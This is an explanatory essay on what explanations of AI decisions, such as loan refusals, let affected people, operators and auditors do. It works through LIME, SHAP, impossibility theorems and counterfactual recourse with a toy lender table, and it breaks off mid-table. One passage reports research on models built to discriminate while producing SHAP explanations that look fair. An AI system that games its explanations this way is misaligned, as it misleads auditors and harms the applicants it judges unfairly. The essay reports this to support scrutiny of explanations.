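# What an explanation of an AI decision must allow a person to do when the decision has serious consequences

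## What is a person asking for when they ask why an AI system decided as it did?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into making the outputs of AI systems comprehensible to people. The concern is older than the name. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) describes how MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a component that explained its conclusions. The concern has become more pressing now that AI systems help organizations make decisions about people. Lenders score loan applicants, employers rank job candidates, and judges in some countries consult a prediction of how dangerous a defendant would be on bail. Someone who loses out usually wants to know why. The loan officer who has to pass on a refusal and a regulator who has seen many of them may want to know too, but an answer that satisfies one of these people can be useless to another.

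### From facts to a decision

An AI decision system is built around a model, a function that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a score or a verdict. Income and age are examples of features. In lending, the score is often an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender chooses a threshold and approves only applicants whose scores reach it. A lender who wants fewer defaults can raise the threshold without changing the model.

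Martens and colleagues note that AI systems can combine several models and usually add business rules, including blacklists and whitelists. So a rejected applicant who asks which factors counted against her in the model may be asking about the wrong part of the system, because the refusal may have come from a business rule outside the model.

In traditional software, a programmer writes the function by hand. For a learned model, developers choose the general form and a training procedure, which then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the outputs fit a large set of past cases. As Zednik explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the developers do not choose the final parameter values. They can normally look them up, but the parameters interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one depends on the values of others. Someone who inspects them one at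 a time will not find a stated reason for a decision.

*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a model that the digital bank Nubank uses to make credit decisions for over 100 million customers. It estimates whether a customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months from now. Nubank's previous model used a table of 291 features, such as a customer's average spending over some period or a credit bureau score, and a person could read the whole list. The new model keeps tabular features but adds a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with about 330 million parameters. The transformer takes in the customer's raw transactions, each coded by direction, size band, date and description, and condenses the whole history into 1,024 numbers. A further network combines these with the tabular features to produce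 the score. Nobody at the bank decided what any of the 1,024 numbers should stand for. If a customer asked why her credit limit had not gone up, the bank could show her all of these numbers and all the parameters, and she still would not know why.

Specialists have the same difficulty with far larger systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the inner workings of general-purpose models as "poorly understood", and according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading AI laboratory now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, considers most of a network's neurons (its individual processing units) readable, but that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees. Even if Cammarata is right, a catalog of readable units would not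 by itself give the reason for one refusal, because the refusal depends on how a great many units combine.

*How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* distinguishes three sources of opacity: companies and states keep things secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to read what they are shown, and machine learning at scale is hard for anyone to follow. A loan applicant typically faces all three, while the bank's own data scientists face only the last. Zednik therefore treats opacity as relative to a particular person. A system is opaque to someone who does not know the elements that matter for explaining it, and which elements matter depends on what that person is trying to do.

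### Who asks, and what they have to do next

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) attributes the field's lack of agreement about the word "explainable" to the number of distinct communities that use it, each with its own purpose in asking "Why?". *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a system by role. For decisions with serious consequences, the roles that matter most are those of the person affected by the decision, the person who acts on the output, and the person who checks the system.

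The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant, a patient or a defendant. A refused loan applicant may want to reapply, so she needs to know what to change. Or she may think the decision was wrong and want to challenge it. Advice about improving her finances won't help with that. She needs to know, for instance, whether the lender relied on a false record or on a fact it should not have used. Tomsett and colleagues include both aims in their scenarios, with a loan applicant who wants a lower risk score and a defendant who suspects discrimination. They also allow that a decision subject may just be curious. A refused applicant may only want to know whether it is worth trying again, or whether she would do better with another lender.

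An operator works with the system's output and acts on it. Tomsett and colleagues split this role in two, because in a bank one employee may enter the data while a more senior one decides, but "operator" can cover both. Doctors who see a suggested diagnosis and caseworkers who see a risk score are operators. They have to follow the output or override it, often within minutes. Some sign of whether this particular output is a bad one would help them, and general information about how the model works may not provide that. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) classifies doctors and bankers as knowing their domain well and the technology poorly, and patients and customers as knowing little of either.

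Auditors and overseers ask about the system as a whole, because they must decide whether to approve it, require changes to it or stop it, and one case is rarely enough to decide that. Speith, Crook and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2024) with an imagined company that uses AI to rank job applicants. April, a rejected applicant, needs to judge what led to her rejection and whether a protected attribute such as her sex played a part. Sam, an outside auditor, needs to judge statistical properties of the rankings as a whole and predict whether future rankings will keep meeting the chosen standard of fairness.

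These people's interests can conflict. A lender may fear that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it, a concern Tomsett and colleagues raise. The applicant may believe she is owed at least that much understanding.

The word "user" can hide these differences because it covers people in different roles. In one of Tomsett and colleagues' scenarios, the user is a visitor to a website that sells its advertising slots to the highest bidder. This visitor is a decision subject with no control over the system. In another, the user is a driver with a route-planning app, who enters the request, chooses the route and is affected by the result. In a bank, "the user" might mean the loan officer or the applicant. A report that an explanation "helped users" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these people it helped, and what it helped them do.

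Research has often been vague about what people want from an explanation. Dhar and colleagues complain that most technical work on XAI assumes a generic user. When papers do name a need, it is often a developer's. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) coded the needs described in 58 papers and found that 21 mentioned debugging or improving a model, while five mentioned understanding a model's strengths and limitations, which is closer to what an operator wants. Methods that suit an engineer with plenty of time may well serve an applicant badly.

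### The chain from method to aim

Most people who ask for an explanation of an AI decision want it in order to get something else, such as fair treatment, somebody to hold accountable, or a doctor who catches the machine's mistakes. According to Speith and colleagues, researchers in explainable AI commonly assume that a method yields information about the system, that this information gives a person understanding, and that the understanding serves an aim such as fairness, accountability or human oversight. They say it is often unclear how each step is supposed to bring about the next.

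An explanation method can produce output that looks like information but is not. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons, a standard analysis identified parts of its brain as responsive to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has the same problem. Feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in an output, is one of several kinds of method that can produce plausible explanations of neural networks whose parameters are still random. Such networks have learned nothing for an explanation to describe. Martens and colleagues give examples from credit scoring, where an explanation might cite the applicant's stable employment when the model never used it, or a method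 might name different "important" features when someone runs it twice on the same case.

Correct information can still fail to produce understanding. Tomsett and colleagues use "explanation" for what the system provides and "interpretation" for what the person gets out of it. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives SHAP values, a widely used form of feature attribution, for the 20 most important features of a case. The officer does not know what the values mean and believes that income alone explains the refusal, so he concludes that the model must be poor and ignores it, although it would have improved the bank's lending. The opposite mistake is perhaps more worrying. A fluent explanation can persuade people that they understand a model when they do not, and they then accept its errors.

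Even when a person really understands an explanation, it may not serve the aim they had in asking for it. In another of Martens and colleagues' examples, a bank truthfully tells a woman that she would have got her loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. It does not tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. She understands what she was told, but the discrimination continues. Telling her the missing fact would not have been enough to end it. Speith and colleagues distinguish knowing whether a system is fair from its being fair, and someone with the power to change the system has to act on that knowledge to make it fair. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) similarly observe in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that society does not generally demand an explanation of a human decision unless somebody can act on it. For example,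 a casino has no reason to ask a winning gambler why he bet as he did.

One response is the abilities-based account that Speith and colleagues favor, which defines understanding, the middle step, by what a person becomes able to do. Whether or not one accepts this definition, it is useful to ask which task an explanation is for.

### A refusal with nothing hidden

Even a very simple model's decisions can be difficult to explain. A hypothetical lender, for example, scores applicants only on whether they hold a credit card and whether they have another open loan. It requires a score of at least 0.65 for approval.

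| Holds a credit card | Has another open loan | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | Refused |
| Yes | No | 0.7 | Approved |
| No | Yes | 0.8 | Approved |
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 | Refused |

An applicant with both a card and a loan asks why the lender refused her. The numbers in the table are made up, but the pattern could make sense. One credit commitment might indicate that someone else has found the applicant trustworthy, and two might indicate financial strain. That is a guess, and nothing in the table confirms it.

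This case has none of the usual sources of opacity. The lender can give her the four rows, and she can read them. What would the lender have to tell her?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that an explanation of a decision should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases came out differently. Here the card and the loan were the only factors. Whether the card counted for or against her depends on the applicant used for comparison. A card raises the score of an applicant without a loan from 0.1 to 0.7, but lowers the score of an applicant with a loan from 0.8 to 0.6. The lender would have approved her with only the card or only the loan. If a neighbor with only a loan was approved, their cases came out differently because she also had a card.

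These answers are all correct, but how much they help depends on what she plans to do. To apply again, she needs to know which change is worth making and whether the lender will still be using the same four scores once she has made it. To challenge the refusal, she needs facts that aren't in the table. For example, she may have paid off the other loan last month, so that the lender's record is out of date, or the lender may have no good evidence that people with both commitments repay less often than people with one. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy", and the four rows help answer only the first. The loan officer deciding whether to override the refusal would want to know how often past applicants with both commitments repaid. An auditor would want the same figure for every row, and some idea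 of who tends to fall into each.

In practice, the lender would more likely send her a single sentence saying, truthfully, that it refused her because of her existing credit commitments. Based on this, she might reasonably pay off the loan, cancel the card as well to be safe, and reapply with a score of 0.1.

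## What do feature-attribution scores tell a person, and what do they leave out?

A lender willing to send the refused applicant more than one sentence could use feature attribution to assign a number to each of her two credit commitments. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, feed a model inputs and record its scores without examining its internals, so a lender can apply them to a table with four rows or a network with 330 million parameters.

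### LIME fits a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model may be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave, close to one particular case, almost like a linear model, in which every feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. LIME searches for that linear model in five steps:

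1. Describe the case as a list of components that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text, or a credit card and a loan.
2. Make many variants of the case by deleting components at random.
3. Run the original model on each variant and record its score.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case. A setting called the kernel width controls how fast it shrinks.
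5. Fit a linear model to the variants and their scores, so that errors on heavily weighted variants cost the most, and keep only a few components. Their coefficients are the explanation.

In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 variants per explanation and kept at most 10 components. The refused applicant has only two components, so the only distinct variants are the four rows of the lender's table. Suppose each row appears equally often in the sample. With a very narrow kernel, the row for an applicant with neither commitment hardly counts. The linear model then fits the other three rows and gives the card −0.2 and the loan −0.1, which is how much each commitment actually counts against her. With a very wide kernel, all four rows count equally, and the card gets +0.2 and the loan +0.3. The kernel width, a setting she would probably never hear about, therefore determines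 whether the two commitments appear to hurt or help her.

The wide-kernel fit is poor because it misses every row by 0.2 and puts her own score at 0.8. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when the original model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest estimating how well the linear model fits and showing the recipient the result, which would be a useful warning for this applicant.

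### SHAP shares out the difference from the average

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for fairly dividing a payoff that several players earn together. Each player's share is the average of what that player adds to every possible group of the others. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the model's features as the players. The payoff is the gap between the model's score for the case being explained and its average score.

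The calculation needs a value v(S) for every set S of features. This is the score one would expect on average if one knew only the applicant's values for the features in S. With n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in the expected score when feature i becomes known on top of S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. One can therefore get the same number by revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that occurs when i is revealed.

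We can learn the refused applicant's two features in only two orders. This example assumes that all four types of applicant are equally common. Before we know anything about her, her expected score is 0.55, the average of the four rows. Card holders average 0.65, people with another loan average 0.70, and an applicant with both a card and another loan scores 0.60.

| Order | Change when the card is revealed | Change when the loan is revealed |
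|---|---|---|
| Card, then loan | +0.10 (0.55 to 0.65) | −0.05 (0.65 to 0.60) |
| Loan, then card | −0.10 (0.70 to 0.60) | +0.15 (0.55 to 0.70) |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | +0.05 |

The values add up as they should: 0.55 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.60.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must sum to the model's score (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its number must not fall (consistency). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the theorem applies only after somebody has chosen the value function v, and that it does not determine which one to choose.

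### What the averaging hides

Canceling the card would raise her score to 0.8 and repaying the loan would raise it to 0.7, and either would get her approved. But from the two SHAP values, which are zero for the card and slightly positive for the loan, a reader would naturally conclude that the card made no difference and that the loan helped a little.

The arithmetic is correct. The card's score is zero because it averages a gain and a loss of equal size. The gain comes from comparing card holders with applicants in general, including people with no credit at all, for whom a card is worth 0.6. That comparison is irrelevant to her because she already has a loan. Only the other order, in which the loan is already known, bears on her situation. The loss it gives is half of the card's actual harm to her result, because half of the borrowers she is compared with also hold a card.

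One can put the problem more sharply by imagining a rival lender with a different table.

| Holds a credit card | Has another open loan | Original lender's score | Rival lender's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The rival's scores do not depend on the card, and a loan always adds 0.1. An applicant with both commitments scores 0.60 with either lender, and at both her SHAP values are 0 for the card and +0.05 for the loan. She would naturally conclude that canceling the card would change nothing and that repaying the loan would lower her score. Both conclusions are correct at the rival and wrong at the original lender. She cannot tell from her score and SHAP values which lender they came from.

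She can still learn something from the values. If she knew that all four types were equally common and that scores run from 0 to 1, she could work out that an applicant with only a loan scores exactly 0.1 more than one with only a card. But the score with only a loan could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85, so she could not tell whether canceling her card would be enough.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) traces difficulties like this one to the method's foundations. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP values explain why the score was 0.60 rather than the average, 0.55, but the applicant wants to know why it was not at least 0.65. The average may not even match a possible case, and nobody in the lender's table scores 0.55.

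In Kumar and colleagues' simplest example, a model gives the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x is the only feature and averages zero across the population. The average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so her one feature has a SHAP value of +2. Her score is already the maximum, and any change in x would lower it, but the positive value might lead her to think that raising x further would help. In another example, the model multiplies several independent features together, each averaging zero. Every feature then gets an equal share of the score, even if a person's value for one is far larger than for the others. Kumar and colleagues connect this result with additivity, one of the axioms that make the Shapley value unique. Additivity suits models that add up separate effects, but they see little reason to impose it on models in which features interact.

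SHAP is not meant to advise people about what to change, but a person who receives its scores still has to do something with them. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) warn in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people may fill in whatever an explanation leaves out, and fill it in wrongly. An applicant who receives "+0.05" without the comparison behind it would have to guess what the score is relative to.

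### No better than guessing

The two lenders are a simple case of a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along a path from a baseline case to the actual one.

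Suppose a loan applicant has only the attribution to tell her whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test between two hypotheses, the first that it would raise her score and the second that it would lower it. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Each is measured in the worst case over all the models she might be facing. If she tosses a coin, both are 0.5. If she always gives the same answer, one is 1 and the other is 0. Any kind of guessing makes the two add up to 1, and they prove that with a complete and linear method the sum can never be higher.

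The applicant's question concerns the model's scores for people very like her, but the attribution also depends on scores across the whole baseline population. The proof works because, however a rich model scores people like her, its scores for other people can be adjusted until the attribution equals any chosen number. Income can therefore have the same attribution in a model where it helps her and in one where it hurts her.

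The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues state that the argument extends to discrete features with more than a few values. It also assumes that part of the baseline population lies outside the neighborhood in question, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The theorem does not apply if the recipient knows that the model is linear.

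Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that attributions also fail outside the worst cases. First, they analyzed a very simple family of one-feature models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the attribution's sign gives the wrong direction for the slope in between a quarter and a half of these models. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and tested whether attributions revealed which way to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data such as credit records, but on images no method clearly beat chance.

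In practice, people draw the inferences that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues on eligibility for cancer trials, which interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that the criteria had no effect on survival. The applicant's card, with its value of zero, shows how that inference can be wrong.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. About 20,000 queries are enough to test whether an output depends on ten suspect features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. The test catches more than 90% of real dependencies with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. Computers can run that many queries quickly, and many questions need fewer. The refused applicant would need only two, one for her score without the card and one for her score without the loan.

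### When an explanation rules something out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether attributions answer particular questions. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask the more basic question of whether an explanation narrows down the model's behavior on other cases at all.

Their framework begins with what the recipient already knows about the model, expressed as a class of functions to which it must belong. She might know, for example, that it is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. Once she learns the output for her case, she can discard every function that would have given a different output, which leaves the *prediction set*. The explanation then lets her discard every function in that set that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves the *explanation set*.

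Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if, when several other cases are drawn at random, there is some chance of drawing cases for which functions in the explanation set cannot produce every combination of outputs that functions in the prediction set can. If that chance is zero, the explanation is uninformative. It is not enough for the explanation set to be smaller than the prediction set, because almost any explanation excludes some odd function.

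This goes beyond faithfulness. An "explanation" that just repeats the output is perfectly faithful to the model, and it excludes nothing.

In the lender's table, SHAP is informative. Before the explanation, the applicant did not know three of the four scores, and they could vary independently. Afterward, she could work out any two of them from the third. She still could not tell what to do, however, which shows that informativeness is a weak requirement. Günther and colleagues themselves describe it as necessary but by no means sufficient.

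The negative results are strong because the requirement is weak. The proofs cover several methods, including plain gradients and anchors. A gradient lists how fast the output would change with a tiny change in each feature. An anchor is a rule such as "income below 30,000 and more than two open loans", together with its precision, the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision.

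| Method | Uninformative if all one knows is that the model is | Informative if one also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a differentiable function, or a polynomial | the gradient is limited in size and cannot change quickly, or the polynomial has limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | a decision tree | the tree has at most a certain depth |
| Anchor | a decision tree, and the rule has exceptions | the tree has at most a certain depth, or the rule has no exceptions |

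The proof for SHAP assumes that the data are continuously distributed. An applicant's SHAP values then depend only on the model's overall average score and on its scores for cases that share at least one exact feature value with hers. A handful of other people drawn at random will almost surely share none. A decision tree with no depth limit can put each of them in a tiny region of their own and give them any score without changing her SHAP values, so her explanation is consistent with every possible set of scores for them. A tree limited to five levels of questions, for example, has at most 32 regions and cannot fit both her SHAP values and arbitrary scores for other people.

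Günther and colleagues prove that for these unrestricted classes any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one, because a flexible enough function can satisfy all of them and still behave in any way elsewhere. If a consumer organization pooled the SHAP values of a thousand applicants to a model from such a class, the collection would be as uninformative as one applicant's values.

These theorems set a demanding standard, under which an explanation is informative only if it rules out some behavior with certainty. In practice, credit models are not picked at random from all possible trees, and someone who thinks erratic functions are unlikely may reasonably learn something from an explanation that rules none of them out. Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on high probability to future work. But if an applicant can generalize from her explanation only because the model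 is simple, she needs some assurance that it is. SHAP values don't include that assurance, so the burden seems to fall on the provider to supply it, for instance by stating a limit on the depth of the tree or on how abruptly the score can change.

### The provider chooses the explanation

A lender has many choices to make when it calculates these scores, though the example so far has assumed an honest lender with none. One choice is the reference population, the group whose average serves as the starting point. The calculation above used all four types of applicant in equal numbers, but a lender could instead compare the applicant with people it approved, or with people who have no credit commitments.

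| Reference population | Its average score | Card | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types equally | 0.55 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Approved applicants, half with only a card and half with only a loan | 0.75 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Applicants with neither | 0.10 | +0.20 | +0.30 |

Each row adds up to 0.60 and is a correct SHAP explanation of the same refusal. The comparison with approved applicants would help her most, because both signs point in the right direction. A lender could instead use the last row to suggest that nothing had counted against her.

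Another choice in the value function is whether to use the known features to estimate the ones SHAP treats as unknown. The conditional version does, so it preserves the correlations between features found in real people. The interventional version fills in values independently of the known features, which breaks those correlations. The two versions give the same scores in the lender's table, because all four types are equally common and so the card and the loan are unrelated. In real data, the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a model doesn't use an applicant's sex but relies on something correlated with it. As Kumar and colleagues explain, the conditional version may then give sex a share of the score, while the interventional version never will. Some researchers want an explanation to reveal such indirect influence, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature the model doesn't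 use.

Both versions have drawbacks. The conditional one requires estimates of how all the features relate to one another, and its results can depend on which features one lists. Kumar and colleagues describe a sensitive feature and a harmless-sounding one that exactly duplicates it. Two fairness audits of what is in effect the same model would reach different figures if one listed the duplicate and the other left it out. The interventional version avoids these estimates but requires running the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The training data contained no one like that, so the model's outputs for such people may be meaningless, but they still affect the explanation.

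This makes deliberate deception possible. Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate illegally against realistic applicants but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that a common version of SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. Günther and colleagues cite a more recent method, by Sharma and colleagues, for building models whose explanations always look harmless.

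Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a provider does not need such tricks. They applied four explanation methods to a single prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a large share to the first of the 12 features, while the counterfactual method DiCE put most weight on the ninth. They also trained a linear model and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on a diabetes dataset. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. So a company choosing between two equally accurate models is also choosing between explanations. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP values of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. This resembles the plausible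 explanations that Méloux and colleagues describe for networks that have learned nothing.

According to Bordt and colleagues, whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the parties want. In a cooperative context, such as a company developing a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it, both sides want to understand the system, so having several explanations to compare can be an advantage. When a bank refuses a loan, it has an interest in its decision standing, while the applicant may want to overturn it. The bank chooses the method, its settings, the model and often the reference data, and it can pick a combination that suits it without saying anything false. The applicant can't accuse the bank of giving the wrong explanation, because a complicated model has no single right one to compare it with.

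A regulator could remove some of the bank's discretion by prescribing one method with fixed settings. But the bank would still choose the model, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could show that one accurate model, or one way of composing the dataset, was inappropriate. They argue that an examiner must be able to query the system to check that explanations have anything to do with the decisions, and that anyone who can do that would do better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the system treats different groups. They admit that more research is needed on what querying can establish in practice. Still, their conclusion agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues' advice, and it is hard to see what an examiner with full access would gain by relying on numbers that the bank had selected.

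Günther and colleagues' theorems make the applicant's position somewhat worse than Bordt and colleagues' argument alone does, because the theorems also apply to well-intentioned providers. A bank's good intentions cannot make SHAP values informative about an arbitrarily complex model.

### Where attributions do work

These objections do not apply to attributions for models in which features do not interact. Lundberg and Lee show that if a model's score is a sum of terms, each a weight w times a feature x, and the features are independent, the SHAP value of each feature is exactly w × (x − the average of x). Suppose that a lender starts from 0.5, adds 0.2 for a card and subtracts 0.1 for another loan, and that applicants with a card, a loan, both or neither are again equally common. An applicant with both scores 0.60, and her SHAP values are +0.10 for the card and −0.05 for the loan. The signs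 are right, and each value is half the size of the change in her score if she gave up that card or loan, because half of all applicants have one.

If the model rewards income, applicants with above-average incomes get a positive value for it and those with below-average incomes get a negative one, although a higher income would help all of them. An applicant who doesn't know this could mistake a negative value for a sign that income counts against people.

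The result extends to generalized additive models, which replace each weight with a curve. SHAP recovers the height of each curve at the applicant's value, relative to the curve's average. Günther and colleagues treat this as the best case for SHAP, but they point out that if the curves can jump without limit, a person who knows the exact height at an income of 30,000 can infer nothing about the height at 31,000. Exact attributions are useful for planning only if the curves are also reasonably smooth.

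Attributions also have a good record of helping developers find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words mattered, and it recovered over 90% of those words. They also applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, and such a classifier would do badly on text from other sources.

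The best-known experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used a classifier deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning looked at ten of its predictions. At first, 10 of them trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that mattered to the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations helped, but the classifier had one glaring flaw, and nearly half of the students had suspected it without them.

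A developer is also in a much better position than an applicant to use a clue that may be wrong. She can look at hundreds of cases, she wants the explanation to expose the fault, and she can test what it suggests. If LIME highlights snow, she can photograph a husky in the snow and check how the classifier labels it. The applicant has one explanation, chosen by the lender, and cannot rerun the lender's model to see how the result would change if her card were canceled.

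## Do counterfactual explanations tell a person what to do next?

A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant, who cannot query the lender's model herself, about a change in her situation that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organizations should offer one to anyone who asks, whatever the decision was. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have approved her at £45,000. She can use this to challenge the decision if the bank has her income wrong. If the figure is right, she will probably treat the explanation as advice. She doesn't need to know the model's parameters to do that, so the bank can keep them secret.

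### The nearest approved case

The ideal counterfactual describes the case most like the applicant's own that gets a different result. Wachter and colleagues find it by turning the usual training procedure around. Their search holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the data about one person. It looks for the altered features x′ that minimize

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual features, x′ is the altered features, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered features, y′ is the target score, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The left-hand term penalizes missing the target score, and the right-hand term penalizes distance from her actual features. The procedure keeps raising the weight λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

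The distance has to put features such as income and age on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation, then adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the typical gap between a person's value and the median, so a change of £5,000 counts for less where incomes vary widely. Minimizing this sum also tends to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

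The choice of distance measure can determine the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. One student had an average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3, and the network predicted below-average grades. With a plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual gave this student an impossible grade-point average of 8.4 and an LSAT score of 20.6. With the distance they recommend, the counterfactual kept the average at 2.7 and raised the LSAT score to 34.9. For two Black students in the same sample, the counterfactual raised the LSAT score and changed their race to white, which is good evidence that the network used race but useless as advice.

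### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to changes that the person could actually make. They define recourse as the ability to change a model's decision by altering such features, and they look for the change a that solves

minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes open to this person. It excludes impossible changes, such as getting younger, giving up a PhD or holding half a credit card. The cost can reflect how hard a change is, for instance how far she would have to move up the population's income ranking.

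Their method covers linear models. In their experiments, a standard solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest change or prove that none existed. The proof is useful because a search can miss a change that exists. Even a linear model can leave people without recourse if it relies on a feature they can't change, such as age. It can also offer unrealistic recourse, such as requiring someone's income to rise from $50,000 to $1 million. A lender that raises its approval threshold may take recourse away from people who had it before.

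Ustun and colleagues suggest sending refused applicants a "flipset", a list of changes that would each reverse the decision. In their hypothetical example, a person could reduce their credit cards from five to three, cut a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

The refused applicant's flipset would have two entries, canceling the card and repaying the loan. Either change alone would get her approved, but if she mistakes the list for a set of instructions and does both, she will score 0.1 and be refused again. With a linear model, she would do some unnecessary work but still be approved, because a change that helps on its own still helps after other changes. Her lender's model isn't linear, and she can't learn that from the flipset.

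### What the recipient takes for granted

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to increase the balance to $14,000. She decides to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Strictly speaking, the bank has told her about only one other case, a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $14,000 in her account. Her plan depends on three assumptions about how the bank's model treats other cases, and all three are false.

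| Assumption | What the saver expects | What happens at the refused applicant's lender |
|---|---|---|
| Going further also works (monotonicity) | A balance of $20,000 will be as good as $14,000 | Giving up one commitment brings approval, but giving up both brings a score of 0.1 |
| The advice survives other changes in her life (stability of the counterfactual) | It will still hold when she is 34 and earns $55,000 | She cancels the card, makes the last payment on her loan before she reapplies, and scores 0.1 |
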